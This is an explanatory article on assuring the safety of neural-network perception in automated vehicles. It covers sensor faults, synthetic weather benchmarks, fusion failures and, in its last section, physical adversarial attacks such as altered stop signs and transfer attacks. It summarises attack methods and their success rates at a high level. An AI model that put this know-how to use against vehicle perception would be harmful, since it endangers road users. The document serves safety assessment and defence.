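# Safety Assurance of Learned Perception in Automated Driving under Sensor Faults and Adversarial Disturbance

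## How an automated vehicle perceives the road and what assurance means

An automated vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes based on what its sensors record. Perception is the part of its software that turns camera images, laser measurements and radar echoes into a description of the surroundings, including where the lane runs, which light is red and who is stepping off the kerb. Neural networks now do most of this processing. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic units that each add up weighted inputs and pass on the result. The weights come from training on labelled examples, so nobody writes a rule for what a pedestrian looks like.

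This is why the networks work so well, and also why it is hard to show that they are safe. Engineers can check conventional brake software against a written specification, but a table of trained weights comes with no comparable specification. Safety assurance means finding good grounds for trusting such a system on a public road despite this. Those grounds have to cover disturbances (many papers say "perturbations"), which are any changes to the sensor data that a network receives, whether a dirty lens or an attacker causes them.

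### From a pedestrian to the brakes

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Jaguar from Waymo, the robotaxi company, struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl got out of the last of five cars queued at a stop sign and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a stopped Chevrolet Suburban. The Jaguar was coming the other way at 17 mph in clear weather. It braked but hit her near its right headlight. She reported minor injuries.

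When a child steps into the road, any automated vehicle goes through much the same stages before it brakes. Sensing comes first, and most vehicles carry several kinds of sensor. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues recorded the public dataset described in *nuScenes* (2019) with two research cars in Boston and Singapore, and the cars' equipment gives a fair idea of what each sensor delivers. The last two columns of the table come from a survey, *All You Need for Object Detection* (Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025).

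| Sensor | What it measures | On the nuScenes cars | At night | In heavy rain, fog or snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Colour, edges and brightness; distance only by inference | 6 cameras, 1600 × 900 pixels, 12 images a second | Poor | Poor |
| Lidar | Distance to surfaces, from the return time of laser pulses | 1 unit, range up to 70 m, accurate to 2 cm, 20 sweeps a second | Very good | Poor |
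| Radar | Distance and speed, from radio echoes | 5 units, range up to 250 m, speed accurate to 0.1 km/h, 13 readings a second | Very good | Very good |

The survey's text calls lidar reliable in heavy rain, snow and fog, which contradicts its own table. The table is the safer guide for a designer. Radar is suited to bad weather but is limited in its ability to tell objects apart. In the nuScenes data, an object 10 metres away returns at most 40 radar points, while an object at 3 metres can return 12,000 lidar points. Forty points may show that something is moving at walking pace, but they are weak evidence that it is a child.

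Waymo (2026) says it combines all three sensors in its sixth-generation system, which is newer than the one in the Santa Monica car, because they complement each other in this way. When rain or grime limits a camera's view, the company says, lidar and radar maintain the vehicle's perception. This is a manufacturer's description of its own product, but the reasoning is standard in the field.

The sensor data then go into neural networks, which may perform one of several tasks. Classification assigns a single label, such as "pedestrian", to a whole image or a cut-out from one. Detection must find an unknown number of objects and locate each one. In the nuScenes detection task, the output is a list of objects, each with one of ten classes, a three-dimensional box, a velocity and attributes such as sitting or standing. A detector can therefore go wrong in more ways than a classifier. It may miss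 a child, place her two metres from where she is, label her a bicycle, or report a child where there is none. A related task, tracking, links detections over time, so that a child detected in successive frames is treated as the same person.

Sensor fusion combines data from different sensors, and can do so at three stages. Software may merge the raw data, for instance by attaching lidar distances to camera pixels before any network runs. It may merge features, the intermediate numbers inside the networks. Or each sensor may have its own network that produces a list of objects, and the software reconciles the lists at the end. Adding sensors does not always improve detection. Caesar and colleagues pointed out that one lidar-only method of the time matched the published methods that fused lidar with cameras.

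The planner receives the finished list of objects, predicts where each one will go, and computes a path and a speed. It passes these to the controller, which sets steering and brake pressure. The car keeps moving while all this happens. At 17 mph, it travels about 63 centimetres between two images from a camera that takes 12 a second, and 3.8 metres in half a second.

### Scores, softmax and margin

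Inside the network, the label "pedestrian" starts as a number. The last layers compute one score per class, and the class with the highest score wins. Most classifiers then convert the scores into values that look like probabilities, with a function called softmax:

probability of class *i* = e^(score of *i*) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all classes)

*Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) works through an example with three classes that score −1, 2 and 3. Softmax turns these scores into 0.0132, 0.2654 and 0.7214, which add up to 1. If the classes are "car", "cyclist" and "pedestrian", in that order, the network's decision is "pedestrian".

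The margin is the winning score minus the runner-up's, here 3 − 2 = 1. Dividing one softmax value by another cancels the denominator, so the ratio of the two probabilities is e^margin. In this example, the winner is e ≈ 2.72 times as probable as the runner-up, which matches 0.7214 ÷ 0.2654. Cheng and colleagues use the general rule that one class is at least α times as probable as another exactly when its score is higher by at least ln α. To consider only confident decisions, one can set α = 2, which requires a margin of at least 0.69. The example meets this requirement but would fail at α = 3, which requires a margin of at least 1.10.

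Softmax makes the values for the available classes add up to 1 whatever the input, so a value of 0.72 does not mean that the network is right 72 times in 100. If the input were an image of a shopping trolley, which belongs to none of this network's three classes, the three values would still add up to 1.

### Three ways to measure a disturbance

A disturbance that pushes the cyclist score past the pedestrian score changes the decision. The network's robustness radius at a given input is the size of the smallest disturbance that does this. Computing the radius requires a definition of size, usually a norm, which a three-pixel image can illustrate.

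If a disturbance shifts the brightness of three pixels from 100, 150 and 200 to 103, 146 and 200, the changes are +3, −4 and 0.

- The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes: 3 + 4 + 0 = 7.
- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length: √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5.
- The L-infinity norm takes the largest single change: 4.

A second disturbance brightens every pixel by 3. Its L1 norm is 9, its L2 norm about 5.2 and its L-infinity norm 3. It is larger than the first disturbance in the L1 and L2 norms but smaller in the L-infinity norm. A statement that a network tolerates disturbances "up to size 4" is therefore meaningless unless it specifies the norm.

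The number of pixels also affects the size of a disturbance in L1 and L2. A colour image from a nuScenes camera contains 4.32 million values. Raising each by one step, which no person would notice, produces a disturbance of 1 in L-infinity, about 2,078 in L2 and 4.32 million in L1. Cheng and colleagues measure disturbances in L1, while nearly all the attack methods that Yan and Yin (2025) list in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* use L2 or L-infinity, so the two sets of results cannot be compared directly. None of these norms measures how likely a change is on the road or how odd it would look to a driver.

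### Where disturbances come from

Sometimes a sensor is broken, as when a camera goes dark, a cable corrupts some of the bits, or a knock leaves the lidar pointing two degrees off. The data no longer represent the scene as the designers intended, and a repair would fix the problem.

In other cases the sensor works as its maker specified and a workshop would find no fault, but the conditions exceed what the sensor can handle. Examples are low sun shining straight into the lens, fog that scatters laser light, and spray behind a lorry.

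Finally, an attacker can choose a disturbance to make the network err. Yan and Yin cite a modified traffic sign as an example and list attacks on vehicle detection, lidar perception, lane recognition and the prediction of other vehicles' paths.

The network receives only numbers, and any of these causes can produce a dim image. Engineers treat them separately because their remedies and likelihoods differ, and because each has its own set of standards. Caesar and colleagues cite earlier work that proposes several sensor types as a defence against all of them ("sabotage, failure, adverse conditions"). This redundancy works as long as the sensors do not fail together. A loose cable disables one camera, but thick fog degrades camera and lidar at the same time and leaves the car with radar, which is the least able of the three to distinguish a child from a litter bin.

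### Average case and worst case

A network's robustness to disturbances depends on whether it is measured against the typical disturbance or the most harmful one. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) expresses the difference in formulas. Here, f is the network, x is an input, y is its correct label, and P is the share of inputs that meet a condition.

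- Ordinary test accuracy: P[f(x) = y]
- Corruption robustness: the average of P[f(c(x)) = y] over many corruptions c
- Adversarial robustness: the minimum of P[f(x + δ) = y] over all disturbances δ smaller than a budget b

A corruption is a simulated natural disturbance, such as fog or blur, that researchers apply to test data at set severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich used 15 types at five severities each. An adversarial disturbance is one that someone chooses in order to make the network err.

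Suppose a tester adds random noise of a fixed size to one image of a pedestrian a thousand times, and the network makes two errors. Its average-case accuracy is 99.8 per cent. It still fails in the worst case, because the test found two disturbances of that size that cause errors, and an attacker could use either of them.

Average and worst-case performance are not fully separate in practice, although the average seems the right measure for weather, which is not chosen to exploit a network's weak spots, and the worst case the right measure for attackers. A camera that takes 12 images a second produces a million of them in about 23 hours of driving, so an error that affects one image in a million will occur about once a day in every car that drives around the clock. The two are also linked mathematically. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) shows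 that if a classifier makes any errors under random (Gaussian) noise, then small adversarial disturbances of those noisy images must exist. But the same paper found that training against adversarial disturbances made networks significantly worse on fog and altered contrast, so evidence of one kind of robustness cannot replace evidence of the other.

### Why test accuracy does not settle safety

Developers normally judge a network on a test set, a group of images they held back from training. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that these usually come from the same source as the training images. The score therefore predicts how the network will perform on similar images, but most disturbances that matter for safety produce images unlike those in the test set.

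When nuScenes appeared, it covered rain and darkness better than most datasets. Rain accounts for 19.4 per cent of its data and night for 11.6 per cent, while KITTI, the 2012 dataset that much earlier research relied on, has neither. But nuScenes contains only the rain that fell during recording, so a tester who wants to see the same scene in steadily worse weather has to add simulated weather to the recordings. Caesar and colleagues mention work that has used nuScenes in this way. *DRIVE-C* (2026) notes that KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo's public dataset do not themselves give systematic control over the type and severity of degradation, and it provides driving clips in a clean version and in versions with 12 kinds of corruption at five severities. Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues observe that datasets also seldom capture rare events such as near-collisions or pedestrians crossing in poor light,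 which are the cases where an error does the most harm.

Networks that are more accurate on clean images still lose accuracy on corrupted ones. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests, the error rate on clean images fell from 43.5 per cent for AlexNet to 23.9 per cent for the later ResNet-50, but the additional errors caused by corruptions hardly changed. Those classifiers date from the 2010s, but *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested four much more recent detectors on corrupted everyday photographs, and all of them lost accuracy steadily as severity rose. For driving, *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports that detection has improved greatly in clear daytime scenes but that too little is known about how it performs in other conditions.

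Even on a test set that included every disturbance, the main nuScenes score would not distinguish between missing a pedestrian on the far pavement and missing one directly in front of the vehicle. The score averages over ten classes with equal weight, and over several limits for how far a predicted position may lie from the true one, the loosest being four metres.

### From the network to the vehicle

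A component-level assessment judges only the network's output, while a system-level assessment looks at what the whole vehicle then does. The two can give very different results, as the Santa Monica crash shows. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. If so, the brakes removed at least seven-eighths of the car's kinetic energy, and a test of the detector would record a success even though the car hit her.

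The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation five days later. In its *ODI Resume* (2026), the agency asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given the school, the hour and the children nearby. The speed limit at the spot was 25 mph, and a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. No measurement of the perception network can show whether 17 mph was too fast past a row of stopped cars, because that question concerns the planner as much as perception.

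In safety engineering, a hazard is a state of the vehicle that can lead to harm, such as driving towards a pedestrian without braking. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a driving system is meant to work; Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives motorway traffic jams and one particular neighbourhood in good weather as examples. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. A claim about the detector can be one step in that argument, which also needs claims about how often each disturbance occurs within the ODD and what the vehicle does when perception fails.

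Assurance also depends on whether a human is supposed to supervise the system. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering society's standard vocabulary, sorts features into six levels. Up to Level 2, they assist a driver. The car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, says the human must supervise at all times and be ready to take over "with or without warning". Under SAE's definitions, a person who stops paying attention is still the driver. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the entire driving task while it is engaged, and nobody has to supervise it. At Level 3, a person must still take over when the system issues a request. At Level 4, Waymo's classification for its cars, the system must reach a safe stop by itself. Automatic emergency braking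 falls outside the levels because it acts only for a moment.

Evidence about perception comes from both Level 2 cars, which a driver must supervise, and driverless cars, but findings from one do not always apply to the other. When a Level 2 car misses a pedestrian and an attentive driver brakes, the error may not appear in any crash record. If the driver is looking at a phone and the car crashes, the causes are both the perception error and the driver's inattention. No one is there to correct a driverless car's errors, so its crash record reflects perception errors more directly, though it also reflects how the planner and brakes responded.

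## Sensor faults, bad weather and how their effect is measured

Researchers study perception separately from the planner, the brakes and the driver by taking recordings from working sensors, corrupting the data in a controlled way and counting how many objects the detector still finds. The method is inexpensive and repeatable, but the evidence is mixed on whether it predicts how a detector performs in real fog.

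### How sensors degrade

Some cameras leave the factory with the lens slightly out of line with the image sensor. Others deteriorate in use, as vibration loosens the mounting, dirt and scratches accumulate on the lens or the electronics age. The curve of a windscreen also distorts the picture. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) examines whether each such cause changes the brightness of pixels, moves them, slows the camera or makes it drop frames. Low sun can drive pixels to their maximum value, and the data then contain no information about a pedestrian in that part of the picture.

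Fog weakens the light arriving from an object and adds scattered light. The Koschmieder model describes both effects. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), this model is also the basis for Foggy Cityscapes, a widely used set of clear street images with artificial fog added.

observed brightness = true brightness × e^(−βd) + brightness of the fog × (1 − e^(−βd))

Here, d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. By the usual convention, visibility is the distance at which e^(−βd) falls to 0.05, so β is about 3 divided by the visibility. A pedestrian 30 metres away keeps 74 per cent of her contrast when visibility is 300 metres, 55 per cent at 150 metres and 17 per cent at 50 metres. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so at 50 metres' visibility about 3 per cent of the light that would return from her in clear air reaches the sensor. Droplets close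 to the car also reflect light back to the sensor.

*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) describes other weaknesses of lidar. A puddle may return no echo, another lidar nearby may add false points, and an obstruction may hide part of the view. The car also moves during each sweep, by 38 centimetres at 17 mph and 20 sweeps a second. Software corrects the points for this movement using the car's estimated position, so an error in that estimate distorts the whole measurement.

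Fusion also requires the software to know exactly where each sensor points and when it recorded its data. If a bump turns the lidar by one degree, a point 30 metres away shifts by 52 centimetres. At three degrees the shift is 1.57 metres, enough for the software to assign a pedestrian's distance to the wall behind her. Dong and colleagues mention that the sensors used to record the ONCE dataset needed recalibration almost every day. Sensors can also lose synchronisation. If the camera data arrive late, the image shows a running child at an earlier position than the lidar does.

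### Turning a fault into a test

A fault model is a rule that alters clean data as the fault would. The rule for a dead camera can simply set every pixel to zero, while a rule for snow may simulate each flake as an opaque sphere and calculate how the wet road reflects light. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines ten such rules for cameras and lidar, each at three severities.

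| Fault | Data altered | What the level sets | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost beams | Lidar | Beams left out of 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Missing camera | Camera | Chance of losing a frame | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Miscalibration | Both | Rotation, and share of data affected | 1°, 20% | 2°, 40% | 3°, 60% |
| Lost synchronisation | Both | Chance that a frame freezes | 20% | 40% | 60% |
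| Fog | Both | Visibility | 300 m | 150 m | 50 m |
| Snow | Both | Snowfall per hour | 5 mm | 35 mm | 70 mm |

The tester applies the rule to a whole validation set, keeps the objects' true positions unchanged, and runs the detector again without retraining it. For the RoboBEV benchmark, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024) applied eight corruptions, each at three levels, to the 36,114 camera images in the nuScenes validation set, producing 866,736 images (*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*).

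An earlier paper, *RoboBEV* (2023), distinguishes a camera crash, in which the same views stay dark throughout, from lost frames, in which any camera may drop out briefly. A detector that uses information from the previous frame can compensate for a short gap, but this helps little when a camera stays dark.

Severity levels are a weaker part of the method. RoboBEV's fog has a "thickness" between 2.0 and 3.0, which doesn't correspond to anything measurable on a road, whereas a driver or a weather station can check whether visibility is 50 metres. Xie and colleagues chose their levels so that detection would get worse without failing completely. This makes the levels useful for comparing detectors, but it also means that the detectors' own performance helped define what counts as "hard".

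### The usual scores, with one worked example

Most driving benchmarks start from average precision. A detector attaches a confidence to every object it reports, and a lower threshold lets in more real objects along with more false alarms. Average precision condenses this trade-off into one number between 0 and 1, and its mean over all classes is the mAP. Caesar and colleagues' nuScenes detection score (NDS) gives half its weight to mAP. The other half comes from five errors, in position, size, orientation, speed and attributes, and these cover only the objects that the detector found:

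NDS = [5 × mAP + sum of (1 − error)] ÷ 10, where an error above 1 counts as 1

Xie and colleagues derive two measures of robustness from it. They compute both for each corruption and then average over all corruptions.

- Corruption error = sum of (1 − NDS) over the three levels ÷ the same sum for a baseline detector
- Share retained = mean NDS over the three levels ÷ NDS on clean data

In simulated fog, the camera detector BEVFormer had a mean NDS of 0.4069, compared with 0.5174 on clean data. The baseline detector, DETR3D, had 0.3912 in fog and 0.4224 on clean data.

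- BEVFormer's corruption error: (1 − 0.4069) ÷ (1 − 0.3912) = 0.5931 ÷ 0.6088 = 97.4 per cent
- Share that BEVFormer retained: 0.4069 ÷ 0.5174 = 78.6 per cent
- Share that DETR3D retained: 0.3912 ÷ 0.4224 = 92.6 per cent

BEVFormer is therefore slightly better in fog, as its corruption error below 100 per cent indicates, although it loses far more of its clean performance there. Only absolute performance matters for a pedestrian in fog. Engineers can use the share retained to judge how far a clean test result overstates the detector's performance in bad conditions.

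Beemelmanns and colleagues call this share resistance ability, while Dong and colleagues report its complement, the percentage lost, as the relative corruption error. Papers also calculate the share from different scores, and a share of NDS can be much higher than a share of mAP.

### What the driving benchmarks found

In the broadest early comparison, Dong and colleagues applied 27 corruptions at five severities to KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo data and tested 24 detectors. The table gives the mAP (%) of one detector of each kind on their version of nuScenes, averaged over the five severities.

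| Condition | BEVFormer (cameras) | CenterPoint (lidar) | BEVFusion (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.65 | 59.28 | 68.45 |
| Snow | 5.73 | 55.90 | 62.84 |
| Rain | 24.97 | 56.08 | 66.13 |
| Fog | 32.76 | 43.78 | 54.10 |
| Strong sunlight | 41.68 | 54.20 | 64.42 |
| Camera motion blur | 19.79 | – | 64.74 |
| Lidar view partly lost | – | 20.84 | 27.17 |
| Faulty correction for the car's movement | – | 11.02 | 27.57 |
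| Lost synchronisation | – | – | 49.02 |
| Average over all applicable corruptions | 22.79 | 49.81 | 61.03 |

On average, BEVFormer lost 45 per cent of its clean score, CenterPoint 16 per cent and BEVFusion 11 per cent. Dong and colleagues caution that these averages are not directly comparable, because each kind of detector was tested only on the corruptions that apply to its sensors. The snow results allow a fairer comparison, and in snow the camera detector BEVFormer lost 86 per cent. BEVFormer's unchanged score in strong sunlight does not show that it is robust to glare. FCOS3D, another camera detector, lost 28 per cent on the same images, and the simulated sun may be too weak a test.

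Fusion lost its advantage in fog on the KITTI version of the test, where Dong and colleagues measured average precision for cars at moderate difficulty. The fused detector Focals Conv fell from 85.88 to 44.55 because corrupted images made its detections less accurate, while PV-RCNN, which uses only lidar, fell from 84.39 to 79.47. In these tests, fusion helped most when the fault affected only one sensor, which is seldom the case in bad weather. Dong and colleagues suspect that detectors performed better in bad weather on nuScenes because its training data already contain rain.

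RoboBEV covers 30 camera detectors and three fused ones, and all the camera detectors lost performance. Snow and darkness reduced it most. BEVFormer retained 36 per cent of its NDS in snow and 49 per cent in the dark, and the smaller version of BEVerse retained 13 per cent in the dark. Detectors that first estimate the distance of every pixel lost the most, since a wrong distance puts the object in the wrong place. Xie and colleagues also compared the spread of pixel values before and after each corruption. Motion blur hardly changed the spread but seriously reduced performance, while fog and added brightness changed it visibly and reduced performance least. How much an image changes is therefore a poor guide to the effect on the detector.

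MultiCorrupt and the later *MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) both tested fused detectors on nuScenes and report the mean share of NDS retained. Five detectors appear in both benchmarks, and each has the same clean score in both.

| Detector | Clean NDS (%) | Retained in MultiCorrupt (%) | Retained in MSC-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | 72.90 | 86.5 | 67.2 |
| SparseFusion | 73.15 | 83.4 | 60.1 |
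| BEVFusion | 71.44 | 83.0 | 54.9 |
| TransFusion | 70.84 | 82.4 | 60.1 |
| DeepInteraction | 69.09 | 79.5 | 59.0 |

The formula and the recordings are the same, so the gap comes from the choice of corruptions. MSC-Bench has 16 types of corruption, six of which combine a camera fault with a lidar fault. BEVFusion drops from third place to last. An "average robustness" of 83 per cent therefore depends on the list of faults as much as on the detector, and anyone who cites such a figure in a safety argument must justify the list.

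In MSC-Bench, the detectors lost little performance when cameras crashed or when lidar echoes were incomplete, but a substantial amount when both happened together. Liu and colleagues also found that fog and lost synchronisation did little harm at the first two severity levels but a great deal at the third, so results from mild fog cannot simply be extended to dense fog. A sixth detector, IS-Fusion, had the best clean score, 74.0, but retained only 62.1 per cent of it.

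*Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) still tests on all 27 corruptions in the 2023 data. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports a fused detector with a clean mAP of 74.9 and a corrupted mAP of 68.5, a loss of 8.5 per cent. These are the developers' own figures and cover 20 corruption types where Dong and colleagues had 27, so they do not establish how much has improved since BEVFusion's 11 per cent. Xie and colleagues also named their data "nuScenes-C", after Dong and colleagues had already used the name. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) treats published scores only as context, because corruption recipes, severities and scoring programs differ between benchmarks.

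Radar is largely missing from this work. MultiCorrupt, MSC-Bench and both versions of nuScenes-C alter only camera and lidar data. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated dataset with three calibrated fog densities, leaves radar undegraded by design. Such benchmarks therefore do little to test the common claim that a vehicle can rely on radar when its other sensors fail in bad weather.

### When a fused detector loses a sensor

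A detector that fuses two sensors may not keep working when one of them fails. Xie and colleagues tested this with BEVFusion, which fuses cameras and lidar. Its mAP was 0.685 with both sensors and 0.625 when every camera image was black. When they removed all the lidar points, every fused detector failed completely, with an NDS of zero, so they kept the points in the 90 degrees ahead of the car and removed the rest. BEVFusion's mAP then fell to 0.079.

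The cameras had not lost any information. Xie and colleagues also trained a version of BEVFusion on cameras alone, and it reached an mAP of 0.356, more than four times the fused network's score. The fused network had learned to depend on lidar and could no longer make full use of the images. The measured loss also depends heavily on the choice of score. Without most of the lidar, BEVFusion retained 47 per cent of its NDS but only 12 per cent of its mAP, because half of the NDS is based on how accurately the detector describes the few objects it still finds.

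A faulty sensor can harm detection more than a missing one. With very dark images and perfect lidar, BEVFusion had a nuScenes detection score (NDS) of 0.679, below the 0.693 of a version trained on lidar alone.

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports tests of five fusion designs under eight camera disturbances and three radar disturbances. Camera disturbances did more damage, and even moderate ones did severe damage, because these designs filter out doubtful radar readings and, unlike camera-lidar designs, rely mainly on the camera. The paper recommends that future systems estimate each sensor's reliability while driving.

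Training can reduce this dependence. CMT, the most robust detector in both MultiCorrupt and MSC-Bench, was trained on examples with one sensor missing at random. Beemelmanns and colleagues think this helped, though they say it needs testing on other designs. SparseFusion runs separate detection branches for camera and lidar and merges them late, which limits how far a fault in one can spread. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) tested a variant of BEVFusion designed for missing sensors, and results with only cameras were still far below those with only lidar.

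### Choosing which disturbances to test

Test results depend on which corruptions are included, so engineers need a defensible way to choose them. In noise-factor analysis, they start from the sensor and identify what could alter its output. Boda Li and colleagues listed thirty such factors for car cameras in 2022. They used a parameter diagram, a standard engineering chart that sorts causes of variation into five groups: differences between manufactured units, change over time, usage, environment, and interaction with other parts of the vehicle.

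Shahbeigi and colleagues build on this catalogue with a method called situation coverage. Experts first select the factors relevant to a given task and operational design domain, then give each a few discrete states. A lens scratch, for instance, can be insignificant, tolerable, or bad enough to impair detection. The next step is to list every feasible combination of states within each group of factors. The usage group has six factors, among them contaminants, obstructions and a knocked sensor. Their states allow 144 combinations, but the experts consider 36 of these inconsistent, which leaves 108.

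Each row of the grid then becomes a condition on a safety requirement. In the paper's example, the detector must correctly locate pedestrians on or near a crossing when the car is 50 metres away, under all the conditions in a given row. This is more useful than requiring "robustness to dirt", because a tester can tell whether there is evidence for each row.

The drawback is the number of combinations to test. The five groups contain 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations. Several groups can affect a camera at once, and taking one situation from each gives about 80.6 million combinations. Testing them all at one minute each would take 153 years. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave picking out the most critical combinations to future work.

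The method also excludes factors that only slow the camera or drop frames, on the grounds that these do not alter the content of an image. In RoboBEV, however, lost frames reduced BEVFormer's NDS by 42 per cent, so a safety engineer would have to cover them separately. The list also needs updating as sensors change. Engineers interviewed for *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026) described sensor upgrades that change resolution, range or field of view faster than the written requirements can be revised. The York proposal is a position paper with no test results, and it is still unclear whether the method finds dangerous conditions that an experienced engineer would miss.

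### Does synthetic weather predict real weather?

Recordings of real fog and snow, the obvious alternative for testing, are scarce. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* notes that Foggy Driving, a dataset of real foggy scenes, has 101 images. Dong and colleagues add that weather datasets come from different cities, vehicles and sensors than the training data, so it is hard to separate the effect of the weather from the effects of these other differences.

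*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* illustrates both problems. Its five camera detectors were trained on 12,424 clear daytime images from the BDD100K dataset and tested on images of real fog, rain, snow and night from another dataset, ACDC. The largest drop in performance was 62.9 per cent, at night. Part of that drop may be due to the new cameras and locations, because the study does not separate their effects from those of the weather. It also reports that buses were the class most sensitive to conditions, but its fog images contain only 23 buses.

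Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared the two approaches. They tested many segmentation networks, which label every pixel in an image, each on 15 synthetic corruptions and on the real conditions in ACDC. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of results across networks, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

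| Synthetic test | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

In the study by Agnihotri and colleagues, networks' performance in synthetic fog had a correlation of 0.349 with their performance in real fog, so it accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation between networks. Overlaying a picture of frost predicted the results better. Agnihotri and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that synthetic corruptions are a reliable stand-in overall and that researchers need not collect real images. The study also used only the middle severity, and its findings for segmentation may not carry over to detection.

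Even a perfect correlation would only show that synthetic weather ranks networks correctly. If artificial fog halved every score and real fog cut every score by a tenth, the correlation could still be 1. The ranking may be enough for choosing between two detectors, but a safety case needs the actual level of performance, and the evidence on that is worse. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) compares existing rain generators with real rain from ACDC, again for segmentation. A physics-based generator pushed performance well below its level in real rain, while two others left it close to the clear-weather result.

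Results for the camera detector FCOS3D also suggest that Dong and colleagues' synthetic rain is harsher than the real rain in nuScenes, though the comparison is rough because the scenes differ. In Xie and colleagues' tests, a version trained only on dry scenes kept 72 per cent of its mAP on nuScenes' rainy scenes. In the synthetic rain, a version trained on the ordinary nuScenes data, which include rain, kept 54 per cent.

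Synthetic weather has a better record as training data. Xie and colleagues trained FCOS3D on daytime scenes and tested it on real night scenes, where its NDS was 0.085. Adding synthetic corruptions to the training data raised this to 0.125, a gain of 46 per cent, but that was still less than a third of the daytime score. In real rain the gain was 3 per cent. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) found that training on a mixture of fog densities worked as well as training on a third more data at a single density, which is a good reason to use several densities.

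However, training and testing on the same corruptions makes the test an unreliable measure of robustness. After such training, BEVFormer's NDS rose from 0.186 to 0.381 in synthetic snow, but only from 0.315 to 0.327 with crashed cameras. Readers therefore need to know what a detector trained on to interpret a high robustness score.

Dong and colleagues report that detectors behave consistently in their simulated bad weather and in real bad weather, but concede that a gap remains. *FogDrive* recommends validating any result on real measurements, which is feasible for dense fog. According to *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025), the DENSE dataset, collected over more than 10,000 kilometres of driving in northern Europe, includes real fog with visibility between 20 and 100 metres, as well as 1,500 samples from a fog chamber. The visibility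 range includes the 50 metres at which Liu and colleagues saw performance collapse, but not 150 or 300 metres, so confirming the reassuring results for lighter fog would require other recordings.

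## Deliberate manipulation of sensors and road objects

An attacker who wants a perception network to fail can choose the disturbance and when and where to apply it. The danger depends on how much control a real attacker has over these choices, and much of the research assumes more control than is realistic. Yan and Yin list 50 classic methods of constructing adversarial disturbances and mark only two as physical attacks. The rest alter stored data, which an attacker at the roadside cannot do.

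### What an attacker knows, reaches and controls

An attacker with white-box access has the network's weights and can calculate which change to an image does the most harm. Developers attack their own networks this way to measure robustness, but outsiders rarely have the weights of a production car's network. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. Each attempt reveals more if the system returns a confidence for every class instead of only its decision.

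The other route is transfer, in which the attacker develops the disturbance on a freely available network, called a surrogate, and hopes that it also fools the target. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes transfer as the most realistic threat to commercial cars, because the cars' software is closed and there is no general way to reverse-engineer it.

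An attack's physical reach matters as much as the attacker's knowledge. An attacker can put a sticker on a road sign in one visit, and it then affects every car that passes, but it has to work in any light and from any angle. A laser affects only the vehicle it is aimed at, and only while it stays on target.

Attackers also differ in how finely they can control the effect. For lidar, the survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes this control in terms of how many false points an attacker can add, how precisely they can set the points' apparent distance, whether the points form a convincing shape, and whether the attack works on a moving vehicle.

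The difficulty of an attack also depends on its aim. A hiding attack, which makes the perception system miss a real object, usually has to work for many frames in a row because a single detection may be enough for the car to react. An appearing attack, which makes the system detect an object that does not exist, may need only a few frames to make the car brake.

### Altered road signs

In 2018, researchers put stickers on a stop sign so that a detector no longer reported it. Their attack, RP2, worked 63.5 per cent of the time on the research network they designed it for and 18.9 per cent when transferred to another, according to figures Wang and colleagues collected. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition, using altered speed-limit signs in real driving conditions.

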